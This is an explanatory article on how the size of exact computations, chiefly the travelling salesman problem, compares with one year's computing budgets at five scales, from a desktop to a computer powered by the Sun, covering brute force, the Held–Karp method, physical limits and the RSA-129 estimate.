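# Exact Solutions and the Limits of Computing Power: From a Desktop to the Solar System

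## What it means for an exact computation to be infeasible

For many problems that are easy to state, every known method of finding the exact answer needs an amount of work that multiplies as the problem gets larger. A small case takes a computer a moment, and a somewhat larger one would outlast the Sun. Computer scientists call such a computation infeasible: it would finish eventually, but not in any time that could be of use. How much time that is depends on how much computing there is to throw at the problem. In 2022 a commenter on the online forum LessWrong, writing as anonymousaisafety, listed five things that people might mean when they call a problem infeasible. Each is a claim that no one could solve it within a year, using:

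- a desktop computer
- a local university's computing cluster
- the best supercomputing clusters in the United States
- all the world's computing resources
- computing resources on the scale of the solar system

The list arose under Nikita Sokolsky's post *Contra EY* (2022), in a dispute over what an advanced AI could work out by calculation, without experiments. The five claims differ greatly in strength. A problem that is infeasible for a computer the size of the solar system is also infeasible for a desktop, but many problems that are infeasible for a desktop can be solved on most larger machines. A reader who confuses these two meanings of "infeasible" will misjudge the computation a problem requires by many powers of ten.

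### Problems, instances and exact answers

In the technical sense, a problem is a general question, and an instance is one particular case of it. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem. *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem* (Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson, 1954) defines it as finding the shortest round trip that visits each of n cities once, given the distance between every pair. One list of 49 cities with its table of distances is an instance. Versions of the problem occur in logistics, microchip manufacture and X-ray crystallography, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*.

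Here the size of an instance, n, is the number of cities. Elsewhere it is usually the written length of the input, which can mislead. Searching for a divisor of a large number by testing every smaller number in turn takes work proportional to the number itself. That sounds modest, but the size of the instance is the number of digits, and each extra binary digit doubles the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that a binary number of only 60 digits exceeds the age of the universe in seconds.

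An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that works for every instance of a problem, and an operation is one of its basic steps, such as an addition or a comparison. An exact solution is the provably best answer or, for a yes-or-no question, a proved yes or no.

Proving that a solution is the best possible often takes more computation than finding it. In 1962 Procter & Gamble offered $10,000 for the shortest round trip through 33 American locations. Two mathematicians, Robert Karg and Gerald Thompson, tied for first place with a route they had found by a hit-or-miss heuristic, a method that often finds good answers but does not guarantee the best one. Their route was in fact the shortest possible, as William Cook (2017) recounts in *In pursuit of the traveling salesman*, but nobody could prove it at the time. Eight years earlier, Dantzig and colleagues had found a tour of 12,345 miles through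 49 cities and proved that no tour could be shorter.

What makes a problem hard at large sizes is the rate at which the work grows. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of operations stays within a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. If the work is n³, doubling n multiplies it by eight, whether n was 10 or 10,000. Under exponential growth, adding a fixed amount to n multiplies the work by a fixed factor: if the work is 2ⁿ, every additional unit of size doubles it. Cook compares the two on a computer that performs a billion operations a second:

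| Operations needed | n = 10 | n = 25 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | 0.000001 seconds | 0.00002 seconds | 0.0001 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 2ⁿ | 0.000001 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 13 days | 40 trillion years |

At n = 10 there is nothing to choose between them.

### Counting round trips

The simplest way to find the shortest round trip through n cities is brute force, which means checking every possible tour. A tour is the same wherever it begins, so we can fix the first city. That leaves n−1 choices for the second city, n−2 for the third, and so on down to 1. The number of orders is therefore (n−1)!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n−1. If the distance between any two cities is the same in both directions, each tour is as long as its reverse, so a program needs to check only half of them, or (n−1)!/2 tours.

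There are 181,440 possible tours of 10 cities, about 6 × 10¹⁶ of 20 cities, and about 4 × 10³⁰ of 30 cities. A machine that measures 10¹² tours per second would get through all the tours of 10 cities in less than a millionth of a second. It would need about 17 hours for 20 cities and about 1.4 × 10¹¹ years for 30, which is ten times the age of the universe.

This growth is faster than exponential because the multiplier increases with each city. The twenty-first city multiplies the number of tours by 20, and the thirty-first multiplies it by 30. A single extra city can therefore take the computation far past a one-year deadline. The same machine would need just under ten months for 22 cities and nearly 18 years for 23.

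Cook does a similar calculation for the Procter & Gamble contest, whose 33 locations allow about 1.3 × 10³⁵ tours. He assumes that Roadrunner, the top-ranked supercomputer of 2009, checks one tour per operation at 1,457 trillion operations a second. This understates the work, since adding up the legs of a tour takes about 33 operations. He estimates that checking every tour would take roughly 28 trillion years. His figures actually give about 2.9 trillion years, but either time is far too long for the computation to be feasible.

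### Instance, algorithm, machine and deadline

In 1962 a number of people wrote to Procter & Gamble that its contest to find the shortest tour of 33 locations was impossible. Cook quotes a contemporary verdict that these letters were "an interesting misinterpretation of the state of the art". The letter-writers had presumably seen that nobody could check all the tours, and concluded that nobody could find the shortest. But a computer program built on the ideas of Dantzig and colleagues now solves the problem easily. The number of tours shows only that one particular algorithm, checking every tour, cannot finish an instance of that size by a given date on a machine of a given speed. A claim that a computation is infeasible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the instance, the algorithm, the machine and the deadline.

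The choice of algorithm can matter more than anything else on that list. For the round trip, a method from 1962 needs a number of steps proportional to n²·2ⁿ. For 30 cities, that is about 10¹² steps, which would take seconds, compared with 140 billion years for brute force.

Whether an exact computation is feasible can depend on the method used. The computer scientist Donald Knuth gives an example in *Mathematics and Computer Science* (1976). A latin square of order 10 is a 10-by-10 grid in which every digit from 0 to 9 appears once in each row and once in each column. Two such squares are orthogonal if, when one is laid on top of the other, every possible pair of digits occurs exactly once. In 1952 a group at the University of California at Los Angeles used a computer to search for an orthogonal partner to one square by filling in the partner's entries one at a time in all possible ways.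 They stopped the search after many hours, when they realised it would take several hundred more years. The mathematician E. T. Parker later found a faster method, which was to find all the ways to place the ten 0s, do the same for each other digit, and then combine the results. In 1959 his program established in under a minute, on a slow computer, that the square has exactly one partner. Knuth estimates that Parker's method was about 100 billion times faster.

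An instance's size does not fully determine its difficulty. The magazine article *1992 why sales reps pose hard problem* (1992) reports that one computer, running one algorithm, took twice as long over 532 cities as over a larger set. Theorists usually deal with this by quoting the worst case, the greatest number of steps that the algorithm needs on any instance of size n. The worst case is a sound basis for a guarantee, but it can be far more than a particular instance needs. *On the Solution of Traveling Salesman Problems* (1998) gives reasons to believe that the approach of Dantzig and colleagues may take prohibitively long even on certain reasonably small instances.

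The theory mostly abstracts away from the machine and the deadline. Since the 1960s, its working convention has been that a problem is feasible if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. This convention is useful because it doesn't depend on the details of the hardware. Reasonable designs of computer can simulate one another with only a polynomial slowdown. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a Turing machine, the very simple device that theorists use as their reference, which can simulate an ordinary computer in roughly the cube of the original number of steps. Cubing a polynomial gives another polynomial, so the classification doesn't change. But the slowdown can make a computation miss a one-year deadline. At 10¹² steps a second, a computation of 2⁴⁰ steps takes about a second, while one with the cube of that number of steps would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years.

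Classifying polynomial algorithms as feasible and exponential ones as infeasible can also be misleading in extreme cases. An algorithm that needs n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but it is already hopeless at n = 2. An exponential algorithm that needs 2^(0.000001n) steps takes only about a thousand at n = ten million. Algorithms this extreme don't seem to arise in practice, but they show that determining whether a computation can finish within a year on one machine requires calculating the actual number of steps, not just knowing how fast it grows.

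### Infeasible and uncomputable

A brute-force search through every tour of 30 cities would eventually end, however long it took, because the list of tours is finite. A problem is uncomputable when no algorithm can answer every instance of it, even with unlimited time. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop running. More hardware doesn't help with an uncomputable problem, but it always helps somewhat with an infeasible one, though perhaps not enough to make it feasible.

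In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that how efficiently something can be computed is philosophically important in its own right, and not just a matter for engineers. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity*, Alan Cobham had already argued in 1965 that the relative difficulty of a computable function is as intrinsic to it as uncomputability is to an uncomputable one. Knuth goes further and considers the distinction between finite and infinite less relevant than the distinction between realistic and unrealistic.

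A known procedure decides, in finitely many steps, whether any statement in a certain language about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers is true. The language is so restricted that it cannot even express the sum of two variables. But Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1974 that an electrical circuit able to decide all such statements of up to 617 symbols must have at least 10¹²⁵ components, far more than the number of protons and neutrons in the known universe. Someone who calls this computation infeasible does not need to name an algorithm, because the proof covers every possible circuit. Nobody has such a proof for the round trip.

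### Work as a power of two

The five scales are so far apart that it is easier to write amounts of work as powers of two, as cryptographers already do. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *security strength*, gives a cipher a strength of S bits if breaking it takes roughly 2^S basic operations. A machine's one-year budget, the number of operations it performs in a year, can also be written as a power of two, so we can compare a task with a machine by comparing two exponents.

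When computing capacity is written as a power of 2, multiplying the hardware or its speed adds to the exponent. Ten is about 2 to the power 3.3, so a tenfold increase adds about 3.3. A thousandfold increase adds about 10, and a millionfold increase adds about 20.

The imaginary machine above, at 10¹² tours a second, checks about 2⁶⁵ tours in a year. Brute force on 20 cities requires checking about 2⁵⁶ tours, which is well within that limit. On 30 cities it requires about 2¹⁰², roughly 2³⁷ times what the machine can check in a year, so finishing within a year would take more than eleven successive tenfold increases in computing power.

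Such exponents depend on what counts as one operation. NIST's requirements for new ciphers allow several measures of computational resources, including the number of elementary operations on a conventional computer and the size of a quantum circuit. NIST expects an attack to meet the threshold on every measure it considers relevant. The choice of unit usually makes little difference here. If measuring one 30-city tour takes 30 operations instead of one, the exponent rises from 102 to about 107, which does not change the conclusion about the machine.

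## How much computing a year provides at each of the five scales

A year lasts about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, or just under 2²⁵. It therefore adds about 25 to the exponent of a machine's speed: a desktop that performs 10¹² operations a second, or about 2⁴⁰, has a one-year budget of about 2⁶⁵. The same sum gives the other four budgets:

| Scale | Operations a second | One-year budget | What counts as an operation |
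|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 10¹² | 2⁶⁵ | Arithmetic on 64-bit numbers |
| University cluster | 10¹⁵ | 2⁷⁵ | Arithmetic on 64-bit numbers |
| Leading supercomputer | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2⁸⁶ | Arithmetic on 64-bit numbers |
| All the world's AI chips, end of 2025 | 4 × 10²² | 2¹⁰⁰ | Arithmetic on 8-bit numbers |
| Computer using the Sun's whole output, at 300 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 2¹⁸¹ | Erasing one bit |

In a year, the world's AI chips provide 2³⁵ times as much computing as a desktop, and the Sun-powered machine would provide 2⁸¹ times as much as the AI chips. When a method needs 2ⁿ steps, each doubling of computing raises the largest n it can handle by one.

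The rows do not all use the same unit. Converting between units can change an exponent by three, or by more than ten, but it doesn't change the order of the rows.

### From a desktop to the fastest supercomputer

The numbers for supercomputers are the firmest because their owners run a common test. The TOP500 list, published every June and November, ranks machines by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 and kept it in November. It performs 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on the test, about 80 percent of its theoretical peak, according to TOP500 (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reports that the fastest American machine is El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with 1.809 × 10¹⁸. The LessWrong comment asked about American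 clusters, but either machine has a budget of 2⁸⁶ operations a year.

Adding more supercomputers does not help much. All 500 machines on the November list together perform 19.57 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 2⁸⁹ in a year, which is only three powers of two more than LineShine alone.

There is no standard figure for a university cluster, but the bottom of the list is a useful guide. A machine now needs 2.857 × 10¹⁵ operations a second to get on it. A cluster with about a third of that speed has a budget of 2⁷⁵ operations a year, and one at the threshold has 2⁷⁶. A university that owned the machine ranked hundredth would have 2⁷⁹.

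LineShine provides a rough check on the desktop figure because it uses only ordinary processors, without graphics chips or other accelerators. Its 13,789,440 cores average 1.6 × 10¹¹ operations a second each, so a desktop with six or seven comparable cores would reach 10¹² operations a second. A powerful graphics card can multiply that by up to about a hundred, at lower precision and on work that suits it, which would bring the desktop to about 2⁷¹ operations a year.

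All these speeds depend on the type of work. A second benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient, uses equations in which most of the coefficients are zero, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. On this benchmark, LineShine performs 22 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and El Capitan 17.41 × 10¹⁵, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). Both figures are about 1 percent of what the same machines achieve on the main test. At that rate, LineShine would perform about 2⁷⁹ operations in a year rather than about 2⁸⁶. A search that repeatedly looks things up in a large table probably behaves more like the second benchmark than the first.

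### The world's computers

Nobody counts all the computing in the world, but there are estimates for AI chips, which now make up most of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, expresses the total in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It estimates that designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and assumes that about 16 million of these were running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates one H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Twenty million would therefore perform about 4 × 10²² operations a second, and 16 million about 3.2 × 10²². Either rate gives about 2¹⁰⁰ operations in a year.

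The total has grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 8-bit computing capacity recently rose 2.6-fold in a year. If it continued at that rate through 2026, the world would end the year with about 50 million H100-equivalents and a budget of 2¹⁰¹. Growth this fast adds a little over one to the exponent each year.

Other counts are similar. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI research institute, gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* reports that the 96 large AI data centres Epoch tracked in November 2026 held 15.8 million. This is a lower bound on the world total, since many chips are in smaller or unlisted sites. The two largest sites, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, together have 2.12 million, which gives a year's budget of 2⁹⁷, three powers of two below the world figure for the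 end of 2025.

The world figure is uncertain because chip companies do not consistently disclose what they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* derives its estimates from company earnings, analysts' reports and press coverage. Most of its 90 percent intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate, or 0.6 in the base-2 exponent. The estimates leave out phones, laptops and ordinary servers, but these probably make little difference, since two billion desktops at 10¹² operations a second would add only 5 percent.

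The choice of unit matters more than any of this. Epoch's figures are theoretical peak speeds for 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch notes that doubling the length of the numbers generally halves a chip's peak speed, so the same chips would do about an eighth as many 64-bit operations. That lowers the exponent by three, and many AI chips slow down even more at 64 bits. If the work also ran at 1 percent of peak, as on the second supercomputer benchmark, the world's chips would do about 2⁹⁰ operations a year. So 2¹⁰⁰ is a fair estimate of what the chips could do at their best, but a given exact computation might get a thousandth of that.

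### What the Sun could power

No computer on the scale of the solar system exists to measure, so the estimate has to come from physics. It depends on the energy available and the minimum energy needed for each step of computation.

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found a minimum for the heat released by erasing a bit, which means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. Erasure turns two possible states into one, so the memory's entropy, or disorder, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory loses. At temperature T, this requires giving them at least kT ln 2 of heat, a limit known as Landauer's principle.

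At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the minimum energy per erasure is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules per second, enough for 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second, or 4.2 × 10⁵⁴ (about 2¹⁸¹) a year. This assumes that a shell of collectors around the Sun catches all its light and turns all of it into useful work. A perfect heat engine at these temperatures would convert about 95 percent, which would not change the rounded exponent. A computer that used only the sunlight falling on the Earth would have one part in two billion of the power, enough for about 2¹⁵⁰ erasures a year.

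The energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature, so a colder computer can do more with the same power. But all the energy ends up as heat, which a computer in space can shed steadily only by radiating it, and a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. A shell around the Sun at 300 K needs a radius of about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Cooling the shell to 30 K cuts the radiation from each square metre by a factor of 10,000, so it needs 10,000 times the area and 100 times the radius. That radius is about 170 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, or nearly six times Neptune's.

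| Temperature | Erasures in a year | Radius of shell, in Earth–Sun distances | Time for light to cross the shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 2¹⁸¹ | 1.7 | 29 minutes |
| 30 K | 2¹⁸⁵ | 170 | 2 days |
| 10 K | 2¹⁸⁶ | 1,550 | 18 days |
| 3 K | 2¹⁸⁸ | 30,000 | nearly a year |

Refrigeration would not avoid this, because pumping heat from a cold computer out to a small, warm shell around it also takes energy. Even with a perfect pump, each erasure would use as much energy in total as it would at the shell's temperature.

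The most generous version of the calculation sets the temperature to 2.73 K, that of the faint background radiation that fills space, and gives 1.47 × 10⁴⁹ erasures a second, or 2¹⁸⁸ a year. This is 110 times the figure for 300 K because the temperature is 110 times lower, which adds only seven to the exponent of two. The arithmetic is right, but a shell at exactly 2.73 K would absorb as much heat from the background as it gave off, so no finite shell could get rid of the Sun's energy at that temperature. A real machine could approach this figure only by becoming enormous.

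An erasure is also a much smaller unit of work than an operation in the first three rows of the table of budgets. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers takes thousands of elementary logical steps, and in an ordinary chip most of them erase information. If one multiplication erases 10,000 bits, 2¹⁸¹ erasures are enough for about 2¹⁶⁸ multiplications.

Present machines are far from even that. El Capitan draws 29.69 megawatts on the main TOP500 test and uses about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, nearly six billion times the minimum for erasing one bit at 300 K. If all the Sun's power ran copies of El Capitan, they would perform about 2¹⁴⁹ operations in a year, which is still 2⁴⁹ times the budget of the world's AI chips. Readers who doubt that engineers will ever get close to Landauer's minimum may find this figure more informative.

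### Computing without erasing

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but not for computing in general. Ordinary chips erase information constantly because they are built from operations such as the AND gate, which outputs 1 if both of its input bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Three different pairs of inputs give 0, and the gate keeps no record of which pair it received.

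A reversible gate avoids this by making every output correspond to exactly one input. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Since the gate also keeps the first two bits, applying it again restores the original state. No information is lost, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum on the heat the gate must release.

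In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any computation can run in this way. The machine records every step, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the whole computation backwards, which undoes the record step by step instead of erasing it. This takes only about twice as many steps, but in its simplest form the method needs enough memory for the full record, which is very long for a long computation. Later versions store much less but repeat parts of the work.

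Brute force suits reversible computing well. The machine calculates each tour's length, compares it with the best length so far, and then runs the calculation backwards before moving on to the next tour. It has to store or erase the old record only when a tour beats it. If the tours come in random order, we should expect this only about 70 times in 2¹⁰⁰ tours.

The physical demands are harder to meet. Circuits that recover their energy lose less at each step only if the step is slower, so a machine that wastes very little must run slowly and make up for it with more parts. Those parts must also be extremely reliable, because correcting a bit flipped by stray heat means erasing the information about the error, which dissipates at least kT ln 2 per bit. A reversible computer would still use energy, but the amount would depend on how often it makes errors, not on how much it computes. The figure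 of 2¹⁸¹ is therefore a limit for computers that erase as they go, and a sufficiently good reversible machine could exceed it.

### Limits from mass and energy

Physics also limits how fast any system can change, whether or not it erases information. Hans-Joachim Bremermann, a mathematician and biophysicist, proposed such a limit in 1962 by combining Einstein's E = mc² with the quantum relation between energy and frequency. Dividing the energy of a kilogram of matter by Planck's constant gives a limit of about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second.

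*Transcomputational Problems*, a 2015 post on a computer science blog, explains the threshold that Bremermann drew from this. A problem is transcomputational if it requires processing more than 10⁹³ bits, or about 2³⁰⁹. That is supposed to be what a computer the size of the Earth could process in a time equal to the Earth's age. Current values for the Earth's mass and age give about 10⁹², so the threshold is a generous round number.

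In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a sharper result. They defined a step as a change to a state that a measurement could distinguish with certainty from the previous one. A system whose average energy is E, measured from its lowest possible energy, can take at most 4E/h steps a second, where h is Planck's constant. The theorem follows from quantum mechanics, so it covers quantum computers too. Two years later the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd applied it to a computer that uses all of its mass for computing. With E = mc², the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for each kilogram, four times Bremermann's figure.

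The Sun has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms. At Lloyd's limit it would perform about 10⁸¹ operations a second, or 2²⁹⁴ in a year. This is 2¹¹³ times the Landauer figure at 300 K, but a computer that used the Sun's whole mass could not also run on sunlight. The planets together have about 1/750 of that mass, which would reduce the figure to 2²⁸⁵. Lloyd worked out the case of one kilogram in a volume of one litre. At full speed its contents would be a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees, which nobody knows how to control or program. Whatever engineers may invent, a computation that needs more than 2²⁹⁴ steps could not be finished in a year with the Sun's mass.

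A better method may still need far fewer steps, as it did for the Procter & Gamble contest, and Bremermann called for refinements and tricks. In an anecdote in the 2015 post, Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, recalls his first program, which was meant to move a knight around a chessboard so that it visited every square. Better methods find such a tour easily, but his program tried every possible move and would have taken about 10²⁵ years. To finish within a year, it would have needed a machine 2⁸³ times as fast, a slightly bigger improvement than going from all the world's AI chips to the Sun.

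### Memory, distance and work that does not split

A computer can run out of memory before it uses up its budget of operations. The 1962 method for the round trip takes about n²·2ⁿ steps and, in its standard form, stores about n·2ⁿ intermediate results. For 50 cities that is about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps, which a leading supercomputer could finish in seconds even if each step takes several operations. But the 5.6 × 10¹⁶ intermediate results, at four bytes each, would fill about 225 petabytes, and El Capitan has about five petabytes of working memory.

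The same thing happens at the largest scale. The planets contain very roughly 2¹⁸⁰ atoms. A machine that had to keep one bit for each of 2¹⁸¹ steps, as Bennett's method requires in its simplest form, could use every atom in the planets and still not have enough. Brute force needs hardly any memory, which is one reason it is a convenient yardstick for budgets of this size.

Better processors cannot remove the delay that distance imposes. Light takes a little over eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth and 29 minutes to cross the 300 K shell, so a signal can cross that shell about 18,000 times in a year. It can cross a 30 K shell about 180 times and a 3 K shell once. The colder designs therefore gain a few powers of two in total work but lose nearly all ability to coordinate it. Supercomputers have a milder form of the problem, since light travels about 19 centimetres during one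 tick of LineShine's clock.

The effect of the delay depends on whether the work splits into independent parts. Brute force splits almost perfectly. Each processor checks its own share of the tours and reports the best one at the end, and in the 300 K shell these final reports take half an hour of the year. At the other extreme, every step of a calculation needs the result of the one before. A single processor that takes five billion steps a second can do 2⁵⁷ of them in a year. It would need about 230 years to do 2⁶⁵ such steps, and adding a billion more processors of the same speed would not shorten that time.

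Most good methods for hard problems lie somewhere between these extremes. A program looking for the shortest round trip can discard a whole group of tours once one processor finds a tour shorter than any in the group could be, so sharing results saves the other processors work. In the 300 K shell, a result may take half an hour to arrive. By then, a processor of that speed will have taken more than eight trillion steps, some on tours it could have skipped.

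## How much larger a problem more hardware can solve

To find the largest problem size n that a machine can solve in a year, we set the number of steps the method needs equal to the number the machine can run in that time and solve for n. If the method takes n³ steps, the largest n is the cube root of the number of steps the machine can run in a year. A machine F times as fast increases the largest n by a factor of F^(1/3), so a thousandfold speed-up multiplies it by ten. If the method takes n^k steps, the factor is F^(1/k).

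If a method takes 2ⁿ steps, a budget of 2⁶⁵ steps can solve problems up to n = 65. Making the machine F times as fast adds log₂ F to the largest solvable n, however large it already was. A thousandfold speed-up therefore adds about ten, as does running the old machine a thousand times as long. The gain is larger when the base is smaller. If the method takes 1.3ⁿ steps, n has to grow by about 2.6 before the work doubles, so each doubling of the hardware adds about 2.6 to n.

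The table gives the largest n for each budget, counting every step as one operation:

| Steps needed | Desktop (2⁶⁵) | University cluster (2⁷⁵) | Leading supercomputer (2⁸⁶) | World's AI chips (2¹⁰⁰) | Sun-powered computer (2¹⁸¹) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | 3.3 million | 34 million | 430 million | 11 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1.3ⁿ | 171 | 198 | 227 | 264 | 478 |
| 2ⁿ | 65 | 75 | 86 | 100 | 181 |
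| (n−1)!/2, every round trip | 22 | 24 | 26 | 29 | 45 |
| 2^(n(n−1)/2), every two-colouring | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 19 |

The last row is for a search that tries every way of colouring the lines between n points red or blue. Each pair of points is joined by a line, making n(n−1)/2 lines, and each line doubles the number of colourings. Eleven points have 55 lines and twelve have 66, so the twelfth point multiplies the work by 2¹¹.

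The Sun-powered computer can do 2¹¹⁶, or about 8 × 10³⁴, times as much computation as the desktop. With the n³ method, this makes the largest solvable n more than 400 billion times larger. With the 2ⁿ method, the largest n slightly less than triples, and the colouring search can handle only eight more points.

Errors in the budgets likewise have a smaller effect on the size of problem that can be solved. If every step took a thousand operations instead of one, the entries in the n³ row would be divided by ten, those in the 2ⁿ row would drop by ten, and those in the colouring row would drop by at most one. This matters most for the last column, whose budget is generous because it counts single-bit erasures.

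### The method of 1962

In 1962, the same year Bremermann called for refinements and tricks, Richard Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a good example of one, a way to find the shortest round trip without looking at every tour. *Inexact Remarks On Exact TSP Algorithms* (2012) describes it as the first nontrivial progress on the problem.

Their method, usually called Held–Karp, works because the best way to finish a tour depends on which cities the salesman has already visited and where he is now, but not on the order in which he visited them. Suppose he has visited ten cities since leaving home and is now in the tenth. He could have visited the other nine in 362,880 different orders. Only the shortest of these can be part of the best tour, so the program stores its length and discards the rest.

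Dallant and Kozma (2026), in *Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems*, set out the calculation. For each set S of cities and each city c in it, let T(S, c) be the length of the shortest path that starts at home, visits every city in S and ends at c. If the city before c is b, the shortest length is T(S without c, b) plus the distance from b to c. The program tries every other city in S as b and keeps the smallest total. It works through the smaller sets first, so the values it needs are already in the table. At the end, it adds the distance home from each possible last city and takes the minimum.

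There are about 2ⁿ sets, each with up to n possible last cities, which makes n·2ⁿ entries. Filling in each entry takes up to n comparisons, so the calculation takes about n²·2ⁿ steps. In a year, a desktop could solve the problem for 53 cities this way, compared with 22 by brute force. Switching to the better method adds 31 cities on the same machine, while moving brute force from a desktop to the Sun-powered computer adds only 23.

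Limited memory reduces the number of cities Held–Karp can handle. At four bytes an entry, the table for 30 cities fills about 129 gigabytes, roughly what a well-equipped desktop holds. The computation needs only about 10¹² steps, so the desktop reaches its memory limit after about one second of the year allowed. With El Capitan's five petabytes, the limit is about 44 cities. Held–Karp on an existing supercomputer can therefore solve, in seconds of arithmetic, problems almost as large as brute force could solve in a year with all the power of the Sun.

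Sixty years of better hardware have not greatly increased the number of cities that dynamic programming can handle. Bellman's *Dynamic Programming Treatment of the Travelling Salesman Problem* (1962) claimed solutions for up to 17 cities. The table for 30 cities has about 14,500 times as many entries as the table for 17.

### Attempts to improve on it

According to *Optimal chain density, entropy, and space-time tradeoffs for the TSP* (Andoni, Dallant and colleagues, 2026), Held–Karp is still the fastest known method with a guarantee for every instance. In *TSP Escapes the O(2ⁿn²) Curse*, Stoian (2024) found the first improvement in sixty years by reorganising the comparisons as a kind of matrix multiplication. This improvement slightly reduces the n² factor but leaves 2ⁿ unchanged, so it would hardly change the number of cities a computer could handle.

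Lowering the base of the exponential would do much more. Andreas Björklund's 2010 algorithm does this for a simpler problem, deciding whether a network of roads allows any round trip through all the cities, whatever its length. It takes about 1.657ⁿ steps, so, ignoring smaller factors, 2⁶⁵ steps are enough for n = 89 instead of 65. Nobody knows how to do the same for the shortest trip in general. *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) reports a proof that no faster method exists among those that, like Held–Karp, only add lengths and take minimums.

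Researchers have made more progress on memory, which Dallant and Kozma consider a greater practical obstacle than time. A 1987 method by Yuri Gurevich and Saharon Shelah tries every possible set of cities for the first half of the tour, solves each half separately, and splits the halves again in the same way. It needs very little memory but takes more than 4ⁿ steps. Even if it took only 4ⁿ, a desktop could solve at most 32 cities and a leading supercomputer 43, which is no real improvement on the sizes that fit in memory with Held–Karp.

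Dallant and Kozma found a better compromise between memory and time. The simplest version of their program picks half the cities at random and assumes that the first 44 percent or so of the tour lies inside that half and the last 44 percent outside it. If the assumption is right, most sets of cities cannot be the start of the best tour, and the number of sets to store falls from 2ⁿ to about 2^(n/2). The assumption is usually wrong, so the program repeats the calculation about 1.85ⁿ times with new random choices. At 50 cities, this reduces the table from 5.6 × 10¹⁶ entries to fewer than two billion, which fits on a desktop. But it also multiplies the work by at least 700,000, which is more than the desktop can do in a year.

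Researchers compare such methods by multiplying the exponential bases of their running time and memory use. Held–Karp scores 2 × 2 = 4, and Dallant and Kozma's best version scores 3.572. Three months later, Andoni and colleagues lowered the score to 3.1819 and proved that methods of this general kind cannot get below 3.1818. They disclose that OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 helped them obtain the results and materially affected every technical section. The speed record of 2ⁿ did not change.

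### Forty quadrillion years

The factoring of RSA-129, a 129-digit number, shows how badly an estimate can go wrong when it assumes that the method will stay the same. In August 1977, Gardner's *A new kind of cipher that would take millions of years to break* introduced readers of *Scientific American* to RSA, a cipher that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had just invented. Anyone who can split a certain large public number into its two prime factors can read messages enciphered with RSA. The inventors printed a message enciphered with RSA-129 and offered $100 to the first person who decoded it.

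Gardner also passed on Rivest's estimate that factoring a number of 125 or 126 digits would take about 40 quadrillion (4 × 10¹⁶) years. People often attach this figure to the challenge number, which is slightly larger. Gardner wrote that the estimate assumed the fastest computers of the day. But according to *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, by Atkins, Graff and colleagues, it assumed an imaginary machine that could multiply two numbers of 125 or 126 digits, and take the remainder after division by a third, in a billionth of a second. By their figures, that is about 100,000 times as fast as a good workstation of 1994.

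At that speed, 40 quadrillion years is enough for 1.3 × 10³³ multiplications, or 2¹¹⁰. Atkins and colleagues could not find out where the 40 quadrillion estimate came from, and Rivest did not remember. The fastest published method with a known running time was probably John Pollard's "rho" method, which needs at most a tenth as many multiplications. They suspect that Rivest used this method and miscounted the zeros. If so, the correct estimate was at most four quadrillion years, which would have seemed just as impractical.

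Atkins and colleagues factored the 129-digit number in April 1994. They used the quadratic sieve, which looks for two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the target. The target then divides x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y), so its prime factors may be split between the two brackets. For example, 91 = 10² − 3² = (10 − 3)(10 + 3) = 7 × 13. For a large target, such pairs are too rare to find directly, so the sieve collects millions of partial matches and then finds some that multiply together to make two squares.

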